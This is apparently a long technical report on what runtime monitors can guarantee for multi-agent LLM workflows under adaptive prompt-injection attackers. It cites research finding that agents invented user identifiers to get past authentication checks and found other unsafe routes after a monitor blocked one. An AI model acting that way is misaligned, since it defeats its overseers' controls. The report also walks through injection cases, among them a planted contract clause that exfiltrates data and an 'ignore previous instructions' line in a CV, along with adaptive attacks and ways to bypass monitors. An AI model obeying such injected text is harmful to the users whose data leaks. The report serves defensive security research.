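# Why runtime verification struggles to give security guarantees for multi-agent LLM workflows under adaptive adversaries

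## Agents, workflows and monitors

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A separate program, the monitor, compares the system's events with a stated rule, such as "no customer file leaves the company network". If the system breaks the rule, the monitor raises an alarm, and some monitors can also block the action before it takes effect. Researchers named the field at a 2001 workshop, and early work at NASA aimed to make spacecraft and avionics safer.

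More recently, researchers have applied the technique to software in which language models take actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) describes how security work from 2024 to 2026 converged on this approach. Earlier defences tried to train the model to refuse malicious instructions, or to detect such instructions before the model read them. Newer defences are built on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail, and they place a layer of fixed rules between it and the outside world. The guarantees such a layer can provide depend on how the agent works.

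### The loop and the harness

A language model only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model's text can lead to actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt, the whole text that the model will read, from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment, and then the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to act outside the model. For example, a tool call in Codex might contain a command for the shell (the program that runs typed commands) to print a file. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model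 again. The loop can include hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message for the user.

Codex sends the entire history again with every query, so the user's request, the contents of a file and the results of a web search sit one after another in a single text. Every model has a context window, a maximum length for one query, so when the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with something shorter. This step is called context compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a summary to replace the history.

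The harness is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many duties for it, including deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run must stop. The harness matters for security because the model only proposes actions, and ordinary, predictable code in the harness carries them out. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore treats the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement.

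### Several agents on one task

In a workflow, several agents share a task. Usually one of them, the orchestrator, divides the task and gives parts of it to others, its delegates. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for example, the main agent edits files and runs commands while delegates search a large body of code in the background. Anthropic's Research system similarly has a lead agent and specialised delegates that work in parallel.

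Each delegate has its own context window. It starts from what the orchestrator wrote for it, does its part and sends back a condensed result. This keeps the orchestrator's prompt short, but Anthropic acknowledges that critical details often drop out after several handoffs. Information about who wrote what is easily lost. If a delegate receives the message "format the following text", the message may not show which words came from the user, which from the orchestrator and which from a stranger's document.

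Agents can also communicate through shared memory, a file or database that several of them read and write. A finding that one agent stores today may enter another agent's prompt next week. The Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious text can spread the same way and resurface long after its source is gone.

An orchestrator often has to give a delegate credentials as well as text, such as an access token for a mailbox. The token lets the delegate act on the user's authority, even though the user has never dealt with that delegate. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) point out in *DelegateGuard* that this transfer of authority is less visible than the transfer of data. They propose a token that specifies exactly what its holder may do.

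### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in data an agent will read, to make the agent serve the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the line as an instruction.

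Older software had a weakness that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a vulnerable program pastes them into a query that the database then executes. Programmers learned to set the structure of the query before inserting user input, so that the database could no longer execute the input as a command. Narisetty and colleagues put prompt injection in the same family. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a similar solution. They disagree mostly about emphasis, since both accept that a database language has a grammar that separates commands from values and that natural language has none. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text.

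Developers mark which passages in a prompt come from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train models to give some of these sources more weight than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how these labels affect the model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped neutral passages from the web in every label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the wording stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. In a short conversation about gardening with a small open model, however, the classifier's scores depended on the style of a passage and hardly at all on its label. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% without any labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as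 the user's words.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about sources to 70% where it measured the most. Training helps against familiar attacks. In one test, standard injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues argue that such models have largely memorised what known attacks look like, which offers little protection against new phrasing. *SoK* (2026), a systematic account of injection attacks, reports broad agreement in the field that, in practice, prompt injection can be contained but not solved.

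### Testing, proof and monitoring

Developers usually test whether a program obeys a rule by running it beforehand on chosen inputs and checking the results. Testing covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. That may be enough against accidents, but an attacker looks for the input that the testers left out.

Static verification uses a program's text, or a mathematical model of the program, to prove that no possible run breaks a rule. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) notes that this becomes exponentially harder as systems grow larger and more complex. Agents present a worse obstacle than size, because an agent's next action depends on a vast array of learned parameters and on text that arrives during the run, and nobody has described that process precisely enough to prove much from the description. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025)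 considers formal verification of language models before deployment impractical for this reason. Some researchers do check an agent's plan in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 such studies among the 38 it reviews, but most of the 15 require a predefined, finite workflow.

Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that model checking, a form of static verification, gives a verdict on all executions of a system model, whereas a runtime monitor checks only the part of the current execution that has already happened. The record of that part is called the trace. A monitor can work from the trace without any account of how the system chooses its actions, so it suits a component as opaque as a language model.

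A drawback of runtime verification is that its verdicts are often provisional. Bollig gives monitors three possible verdicts: the rule holds, the rule fails, or the question is still open. For example, if the rule is that a confidential file never goes to an outside address, the question is still open after twenty harmless actions, because the twenty-first may break the rule. If an agent then emails the file to an outside address, the verdict is that the rule fails.

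Cassar reserves the term runtime verification for monitors that detect violations without intervening. Runtime enforcement places the monitor between the system and its surroundings, where it can suppress an action before it happens. Cassar requires an enforcing monitor to be sound, meaning that it always upholds the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not disturb a run that was behaving well. A monitor that blocks every email is sound but useless, because nearly all its interventions are false blocks, meaning that they stop legitimate actions. Dantas and colleagues observe that the literature on agents commonly uses "runtime monitoring" for both detection and enforcement. Keeping a secret requires enforcement, because an alarm can start an investigation but cannot recall text that has already been sent.

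### A contract with a planted clause

Tran-Truong and colleagues give a small example that combines all these parts. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting of the summary. But one clause of the contract contains an attacker's instruction to send all the restrictive covenants (the terms that limit what a party may do) to an outside web address before formatting.

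The harness opens the contract in response to a tool call and appends it, including the planted instruction, to the orchestrator's prompt. The orchestrator then writes a message to the delegate with the text to format. If the instruction survives into that message, it reaches the delegate from the agent whose instructions the delegate is meant to follow. The delegate produces a tool call that posts the covenants to the attacker's address, and the harness runs the call if the delegate has a tool for posting to the web. The attack requires no break-in, stolen password or unusually susceptible model. When Tran-Truong and colleagues gave two open models 45 attacked cases from workflows of this type, one model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and the other in 44.

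A monitor could intervene at four points in such a workflow. The last, the tool call, is the easiest to judge because the request names a destination, which simple code can check against an approved list without interpreting the contract. The difficulty is covering every tool. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not apply to tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

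The monitor could act earlier, on the message from the orchestrator to the delegate. But that message is prose, so the monitor would have to tell whether a sentence in it is a contract term or a command, the same distinction the model failed to make. A more modest monitor could check only whether the message contains material from the contract and whether the delegate is allowed to receive it. Writes to shared memory also need attention because, although nothing leaks at the time of writing, any agent that later reads the entry takes in the planted instruction, perhaps during a different task.

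That leaves delegation, when the orchestrator hands over tools and credentials. Formatting a summary does not require access to outside addresses. If the monitor stops the orchestrator from passing on that access, the delegate cannot send the text out, even if it reads and follows the planted instruction.

How well these checks work depends on the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who controls at least one source of text that the agents read, knows the design of the system and its defences, and can revise the attack to get around them. The attacker cannot alter the model or the layer that enforces the rules. In the contract example, the attacker can try a second contract with a reworded clause, then a third, or a note in shared memory if the clauses keep failing. A low success rate per attempt is weak protection here, because one success is enough to disclose the covenants.

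A guarantee would have to be a different kind of statement, such as that the contract's text goes only to addresses the user has approved, whatever the agents read. It would also have to include the conditions it depends on. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system with formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. The guarantees of runtime monitors covered only single steps or short stretches of a task. This leaves open what anyone can truthfully promise about this workflow if the attacker controls some of the text and may try again.

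## What a runtime monitor can guarantee, and on which conditions

The guarantees a monitor can give about the contract workflow depend first on the rule it has to enforce, because some rules cannot be enforced by any program that follows a run as it happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies this limit for monitors that observe the steps of a running program and halt it if the next step would break the rule. These monitors have no information about later steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls, operating system security kernels and most other enforcement mechanisms of the time fit this description, as does a program that checks an agent's tool calls one at a time.

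### Which rules a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider defines a policy broadly, as a predicate on sets of runs, where a run is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. A system corresponds to the set of all runs it could produce, so it either satisfies a policy or violates it. He then derives three conditions that a policy must meet for a halting monitor to enforce it.

The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run is acceptable under the policy must depend on that run alone. Formally, there must be a test p on single runs such that a set of runs Π satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in Π. Schneider calls a policy of this form a property.

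A violation must also be permanent, so if p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, p(τσ) must be false for every continuation σ. Otherwise p would accept some longer run that begins with τ, but the monitor still could not let τ pass, because the program might stop before completing that longer run.

Finally, a violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, then p must already reject the first i steps of σ, for some number i. Otherwise the monitor would never detect a violation to act on.

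Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. The term dates to 1977, when Leslie Lamport used it for requirements that some "bad thing" never happens. "No email goes to an address outside the approved list" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a particular email and the agent can't undo it later. Schneider proved that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. There are a few safety properties that it can't enforce.

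### No Send after FileRead

A security automaton is Schneider's way of writing such a policy down. It has a set of states and reads the run one step at a time. If its current state has a transition for the next step, the program may take that step. If there is no transition, the monitor halts the program. His first example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, which takes only two states:

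| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt | Allow |

Suppose an agent emails a colleague to ask which contract to summarise, opens the contract, and then tries to email the contract's text to a stranger. The first email leaves the automaton in its starting state. Opening the contract moves the automaton to "file read", which has no transition for Send, so the monitor halts the agent before the second email goes out. The automaton records only whether the agent has read a file, and the monitor does not need to interpret the contract or work out why the agent wanted to send the email.

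Most of the difficulty is in defining "Send" and "FileRead". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of Send has to include them all. For an agent, this means listing every sink (any place data can be sent). Email is an obvious one, but an agent can also send the contract's text in the URL of a web request or in a comment on a public page. If the definition omits a sink, the contract can leak through it even though the automaton enforces its rule correctly. The automaton must also receive both events, which takes extra work when one agent reads the file and another sends the message.

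### Why secrecy is a different kind of rule

The user in this example wants outsiders to learn nothing about the contract and does not really care whether messages follow file reads. Keeping outsiders from learning anything is a rule about information flow, and no test on single runs can express it.

Whether a run leaks a secret depends on what the program's other possible runs would have shown. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and publishes another bit, which gives four possible runs. If all four are equally likely, the published bit reveals nothing about the secret. If the two runs in which the bits differ are removed, the published bit always equals the secret. A test that accepted all four runs one by one would also have to accept the remaining two, even though the program now leaks the secret.

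*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. In its example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a meeting and allows it to disclose when the user is busy but not why. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so each run is unobjectionable on its own. But if the choice depends on the reason for the busy slot, the offer reveals something about that reason.

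The rule here is that any two runs that agree on everything the assistant may disclose must also agree on what it does disclose. Every run agrees with itself, so each run on its own satisfies the rule. A monitor that observes one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any run, so it detects none of these leaks. The proof does not depend on how the monitor reaches its decisions, so a more intelligent monitor would not help.

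Pandey and colleagues also had nine language models judge such runs step by step. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked a step in a harmless control run. All nine stopped an openly malicious email in every trial. When the researchers showed the same models both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and the ninth did so in 17 of 30 trials. How often agents leak in this way is less clear. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no case in 80 runs, though no single-run monitor could have confirmed that result.

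Monitors that protect secrets therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, which also blocks some harmless actions. Under the rule No Send after FileRead, for example, an agent that has read any file, even a recipe, can no longer email anyone. An agent whose job is to summarise a contract and email the summary to its owner can never finish. Schneider points out the extreme case, a policy that forbids every run and so implies every other policy. Finer rules, such as those based on taint tracking (labelling data and following the labels), block less, but they are still substitutes for secrecy itself.

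A system can also prevent the leak without detecting it. If the model that writes the reply receives only the list of free and busy times, its reply cannot depend on the reasons. Pandey and colleagues note that this requires an extra execution and loses any benefit the hidden context would have provided.

### Deadlines, and promises that something will happen

Halting monitors cannot enforce promises that something good will eventually happen. For example, no finite wait violates the rule that nobody waits forever for a shared resource, because the resource may still come free. Schneider also gives the example of a seller who has taken payment. An automaton can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop. Similarly, a monitor can keep an agent from misusing a mailbox, but it cannot make the agent answer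 the mail.

Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a violation of "nobody waits longer than 60 seconds" happens at a definite moment. A monitor that can only halt the program still cannot enforce this deadline, since the clock keeps running after the program stops. It can enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory. They divide actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. One of their example policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can refuse the login, so the policy is enforceable. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request.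 This policy is not enforceable, because a tick causes the violation and the monitor can only observe ticks. They prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when every violation results from an action that the monitor can prevent, a computer can decide whether a finite run is still acceptable, and a run in which nothing has happened yet counts as acceptable.

A monitor can observe but not prevent much of what happens to an agent. For example, it may be unable to stop an outsider's email from reaching the agent's mailbox, but it can still record the arrival and refuse certain tool calls afterwards.

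### Monitors that do more than halt

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors with more options, called edit automata, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is not a safety property, because a run that stops after the payment breaks the rule, but a later confirmation would repair it. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding back the payment while reporting to the program that it went through. It releases both the payment and the confirmation when the program issues the confirmation. If no confirmation comes, it never releases the payment.

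This technique works for a class of rules that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. For these rules, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are acceptable. The class includes every safety property, as well as rules that a transaction may violate partway through but satisfy by the end.

A monitor cannot keep up this pretence when the program needs a response from the outside world. It cannot pretend to send an email, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Agents constantly meet this limit because the result of one tool call goes into the prompt for the next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) therefore models an agent's monitor as a gate that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect. If the gate has correct information about everything the policy checks in each action,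 it can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can represent (apart from a policy that permits nothing). It cannot enforce the payment rule, because it cannot take back a payment it has allowed, and blocking one may disturb a run in which the confirmation was about to follow.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds an agent's effects in a staging area and releases them after a later check. When it refuses an effect, it has to notify the agent, or the agent will continue as if the action had happened. Holding effects back is compatible with Ray's result, because the two designs suit different actions. A calendar invitation can usually wait until the end of a task, but the agent needs the results of a web search to continue.

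Other researchers have given monitors access to more than one run. A rule that compares runs, like the one about the calendar, is called a hyperproperty. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) built a working enforcer for systems that produce a fixed number of runs in parallel. For systems that produce one session after another without limit, they proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given rule is enforceable. An enforcer can still handle easier cases, such as correcting only the rest of the current session.

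The computation required grows quickly with the number of runs. In one experiment, the enforcer had to ensure that a protocol treated two processes alike across a pair of runs. Preparation took 313 seconds, after which the enforcer handled runs of 10,000 steps in less than a fifth of a second. With more than two runs, preparation did not finish within two hours. The protocol had five inputs and ten relevant outputs, far fewer than an agent that writes free text. Coenen and colleagues also note that halting is a poor response to a privacy violation, because an attacker may learn something from the halt itself.

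*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) proposes a monitor that constructs comparison runs itself, using functions that come with the rule, so it need not wait for a suitable second run to occur. For the calendar, a useful comparison would be the same request with a different reason behind the busy slot. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one difference between two runs may be chance. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can establish with certainty whether an agent of this kind leaks information, so the monitor can at best gather statistical evidence of a leak.

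### Several monitors on one system

Schneider shows that if several monitors observe the same system and any one of them can halt it, together they enforce all of their policies, because a run continues only while every monitor accepts it. An engineer can therefore write one monitor for payments and another for email, and check each separately. Adding a monitor never weakens the existing ones, though it can wrongly block more runs.

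The conjunction contains only the rules that somebody wrote. Pandey and colleagues tested this with a calendar agent that ran on the open model Qwen3-30B. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent disclosed more in total than the user had consented to, although each disclosure was permissible by itself. A monitor that compared each action with the declared purpose reduced this only to 20 of 60 runs. A monitor that kept a running total eliminated the problem and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. No theorem prevents a monitor from enforcing a limit on the total, which is an ordinary safety property, but the first monitor enforced a different rule.

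### The guarantee

These results allow a precise statement of what a monitor can promise. The argument has four premises:

- Enforceable policy: the policy is a safety property, and the monitor can compute whether the next action would break it and can prevent that action.
- Complete mediation: every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect.
- Trustworthy trace: the events that the monitor reads happened as recorded and come from the stated source.
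- Tamper resistance: neither the attacker nor the agents can alter the monitor or its policy.

If all four hold, no run violates the policy. Because the policy is enforceable, any violation would have to start with a first action that breaks it, and the monitor is able to detect and prevent that action. Complete mediation ensures that the action reaches the monitor before it takes effect. The monitor then checks it against an accurate record of all relevant earlier events, because the trace is trustworthy, and applies the intended rule, because nobody has tampered with the monitor. It therefore blocks the action before the policy is violated.

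The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chose the action, so it covers every action the agent might propose, however unlikely. The randomness of language models therefore doesn't by itself prevent a monitor from guaranteeing a safety property. The proof also covers repeated attempts. An adversary who rewords a clause in the next contract may change what the agent proposes, but the monitor applies the same rule to the new proposal. An adaptive adversary would do better to attack one of the proof's premises.

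*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a theorem of this form for agents that look for security flaws in websites. In the paper's example, a client allows an agent to send two kinds of read-only request to the client's own subdomains, up to 10,000 in total. A page on the site contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to an attacker's address. The agent may well obey, but the monitor refuses the request because its target is outside the permitted domain. The theorem holds even if the agent deliberately tries to break the rules. The researchers checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but Lean cannot check whether a real installation satisfies the theorem's premises.

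Complete mediation is a demanding assumption for agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes the principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act except through the monitor. Here "the agent" has to include the model, the code that drives it and every process that either starts. *guardscope* (2026) describes how easily an action can bypass the monitor. A gateway in front of the harness receives tool requests in full detail, but it may miss actions when the harness starts tool servers as local processes or when code that the agent runs opens a network connection directly.

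As policies become more refined, it becomes harder to ensure that the trace they rely on is trustworthy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studies monitors that check rules about the order, timing and content of tool calls. It reports that such rules can separate harmful runs from harmless ones more finely, but that they then depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write to. For example, a rule that allows payments only to suppliers mentioned in an earlier email offers little protection if the attacker can send that email.

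Tamper resistance rules out the simplest design, which is to write the policy into the agent's prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that untrusted data in the same prompt can override the policy, so the monitor has to be outside the model. Schneider had already required that the monitored program be unable to write to the automaton's state or transitions.

### When the policy holds and the user is still harmed

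A monitor can guarantee only that a run obeys the policy, and a run that obeys the policy can still harm the user. Suppose the monitor in the contract workflow ensures that the contract's text goes only to approved addresses. The attacker could instead use the clause to instruct the orchestrator to leave the harshest covenant out of the summary. The run would still obey the policy, but the user could sign the contract without knowing about that covenant.

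David and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover mistakes in the policy or information that an agent hides in the timing or content of permitted requests. A request to an authorised server may carry an attack in its body. They recommend checking request bodies for attacks, but class this check as mitigation, with no formal guarantee.

Dantas and colleagues found no system with guarantees for a whole task. They also report measurements in which agents got past authentication checks by making up user identifiers, and in which agents found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one. A rule that requires an identifier before access gives little protection if the check accepts an invented one.

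A stricter policy can close part of the gap, but only where a program can decide whether an action complies. "The summary omits no covenant" has the right logical form, since one run is enough to judge it and a violation occurs at the moment of delivery, but we lack a program that can reliably tell whether a covenant is absent. Ray's examples also differ in how easily a program can check them. Enforcing a daily limit on transfers requires only addition and a trustworthy clock, and enforcing a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access requires only a record of the withdrawal. But enforcing a ban on emailing personal data to strangers requires recognising personal data, and for that Ray has to rely on a judge that sometimes gets it wrong.

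## Attackers who adapt, and monitors that only estimate

A judge that is sometimes wrong, like the one Ray uses to recognise personal data, can be good enough against accidents, but an adaptive adversary deliberately searches for its mistakes. How soon the adversary finds one depends on what they know about the system, what text they can put into it, how many attempts they get, and what they learn from each attempt.

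### What the attacker knows, writes and sees

Researchers make different assumptions on these points. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. This attacker can write anything into the data the agent's tools return, watch what the agent does, and revise the text.

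*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less. Its attacker does not know which defence is running or what the user has asked for, and has only a general idea of existing kinds of defence from published research. The attacker can write to at least one place the agent will read, such as a hotel review or an email, and can keep submitting new versions. The only feedback is whether a version worked. Someone trying to redirect payments to their own account, for example, sees the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed. Anyone who can post a review and pay for access to a good language model has these resources.

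In both studies, the attacker cannot alter the model, the harness or the defence. The experiments therefore assume tamper resistance and measure how often an attack gets past a defence that is working as designed.

A static attacker writes the attack text before the agent's run begins and never queries the target. In most benchmarks, researchers run a fixed list of such attacks against every defence. This makes results easy to compare, but a defence can score well just by recognising the texts on the list.

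### A hundred attempts at a 99% filter

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. All n attempts fail with probability 0.99ⁿ, so at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A filter that stops 99.9% only delays the attacker, who then needs 1,000 attempts for a 63% chance and 3,000 for 95%. The attacker can also spread attempts across targets. Trying once at each of 300 firms that use the 99% filter gives a 95% chance of succeeding at one or more of them.

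Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked text gains nothing, so repetition does worse than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than it predicts, because each new attempt builds on the most successful earlier ones. In that case, the 99% figure applies to the first attempt and may be far too high for the fiftieth.

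*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated attacks on a chatbot whose system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained three secrets. A second language model attacked the chatbot, making ten attempts per round and revising its approach between rounds. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the system prompt it revealed. Five of the defences relied on a language model and were tested on their own. None of them allowed a score of 0.9 in the first 25 rounds, but all five eventually did, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277, and each time the score jumped there from near zero.

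Independent attempts would also often produce a late, sudden success, so the timing alone is not evidence that the attacker was learning. The individual revisions are better evidence. In one example, an attempt's score rose from 0.10 to 0.95 after a single revision.

More attempts also help attackers against the newest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that the most robust model they tested resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries, but in only 66% after the full budget of 320.

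### The same defences under static and adaptive attacks

He et al. compared static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, banking and travel tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. They tested seven defences, including classifiers that look for injected text, reminders in the prompt, and special training of the model. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate of the best attack against each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

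Part of the 20-point gap may come from the choice of cases rather than from adaptation. Static attacks ran on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, which they call a vulnerable subset. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

He and colleagues attribute the gap to what the defences check. Most check whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can change how a text looks without changing its purpose. The researchers therefore trained models to reason about whether their next action follows from the user's task. Adaptive attacks then succeeded in an average of 2.92% of cases on one model and 3.75% on the other. This is a large improvement, but the researchers tested only six attacks, and a different one might succeed more often.

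*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attack study, had similar findings. It bypassed 12 published defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

Neither comparison included system-level defences, which restrict what the agent may do, whatever it has read. These are the closest to a monitor that enforces a rule. Ma and colleagues included them in a test of ten defences on five models, giving their adaptive attacker six rounds of revision for each goal. The table shows some of their results on 389 attacked AgentDojo cases for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and rather susceptible model.

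| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed with no attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | A classifier removes sentences that look like injections | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A trained language model removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | A language model plans the task and checks each step against the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
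| Progent | A language model writes rules for the task, and ordinary code enforces them | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Code blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted data | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Code checks every tool call against rules on where its arguments came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new text every time, so it could not fall back on the original. A real attacker could use both, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide.

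PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. DRIFT did much better, but adaptive attacks still more than doubled its failures on all five models, from 10 cases to 25 on this one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the language model that DRIFT uses as a judge. Rewording the attacks helped little or not at all against Progent, ROPE and CaMeL. ROPE and CaMeL trace values to their source, and Ma and colleagues conclude that they resist rewording "whenever their policies are correctly specified".

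This protection can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With CaMeL, the agent completed 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, both models tested completed fewer than 7% of tasks with Progent. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies. An agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse, so a low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate. ROPE had the best combination of the two rates. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it lowered task completion by 3.4 percentage points and let through 2.9% of adaptive attacks.

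The attacks' success also depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. When the user specified the action and all its details, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 17% of cases. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, they succeeded in 13 of 24 cases. This sample is small, but there is good reason to expect the difference. If an agent's job is to work through a to-do list, a malicious entry may differ from a legitimate one only in who wrote it, which a classifier can't detect from the wording.

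A developer could train the classifier on the attacks that got through. Ma and colleagues think this is worth doing, but point out that the attacker can then run the same search against the improved classifier. The defender has to commit to a classifier before the attacker adapts to it.

### The filter that leaked nothing

Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself leaked something. Those with an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks a reply if it contains text from the system prompt, and it runs the same text comparison whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to do.

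However, the filter had an unusually easy task, because it was given the secrets in advance as exact strings and only had to search for them. The scoring similarly counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the system prompt. A reply that conveyed a secret in some other form would have passed the filter and also scored zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the code enforced its rule that certain strings never appear in a reply, but much weaker evidence that the attacker could not have learned the secrets. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

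The contract workflow has no such strings. The user asked for a summary of the covenants, and that summary reveals them without repeating seven words of the contract. A monitor can still check where the summary goes, but it cannot detect the confidential content by matching text.

### Monitors that compute a risk

Some monitors estimate how likely a run is to go wrong later, and step in when the risk is too high, instead of deciding whether the next action breaks a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot breaks no rule when it goes to fetch a parcel, but a useful monitor would step in before the ten minutes are up.

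ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by experts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state. The developers then record runs of the agent before deployment and count how often it moves between each pair of states. For example, 31 of 184 recorded moves out of the state "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is about 17%. A small correction gives possible moves a positive probability even if they never occurred in the recordings. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

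During a run, the monitor looks up the current state and computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from there. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, though the agent can ignore the warning.

Wang and colleagues also give a bound on the error. Write P for the true probability of staying safe and P̂ for the estimate. With enough recorded runs,

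Pr( |P̂ − P| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. This means that if the developers repeated the recording many times and built a model from each set of runs, at least 95% of the models would be that accurate.

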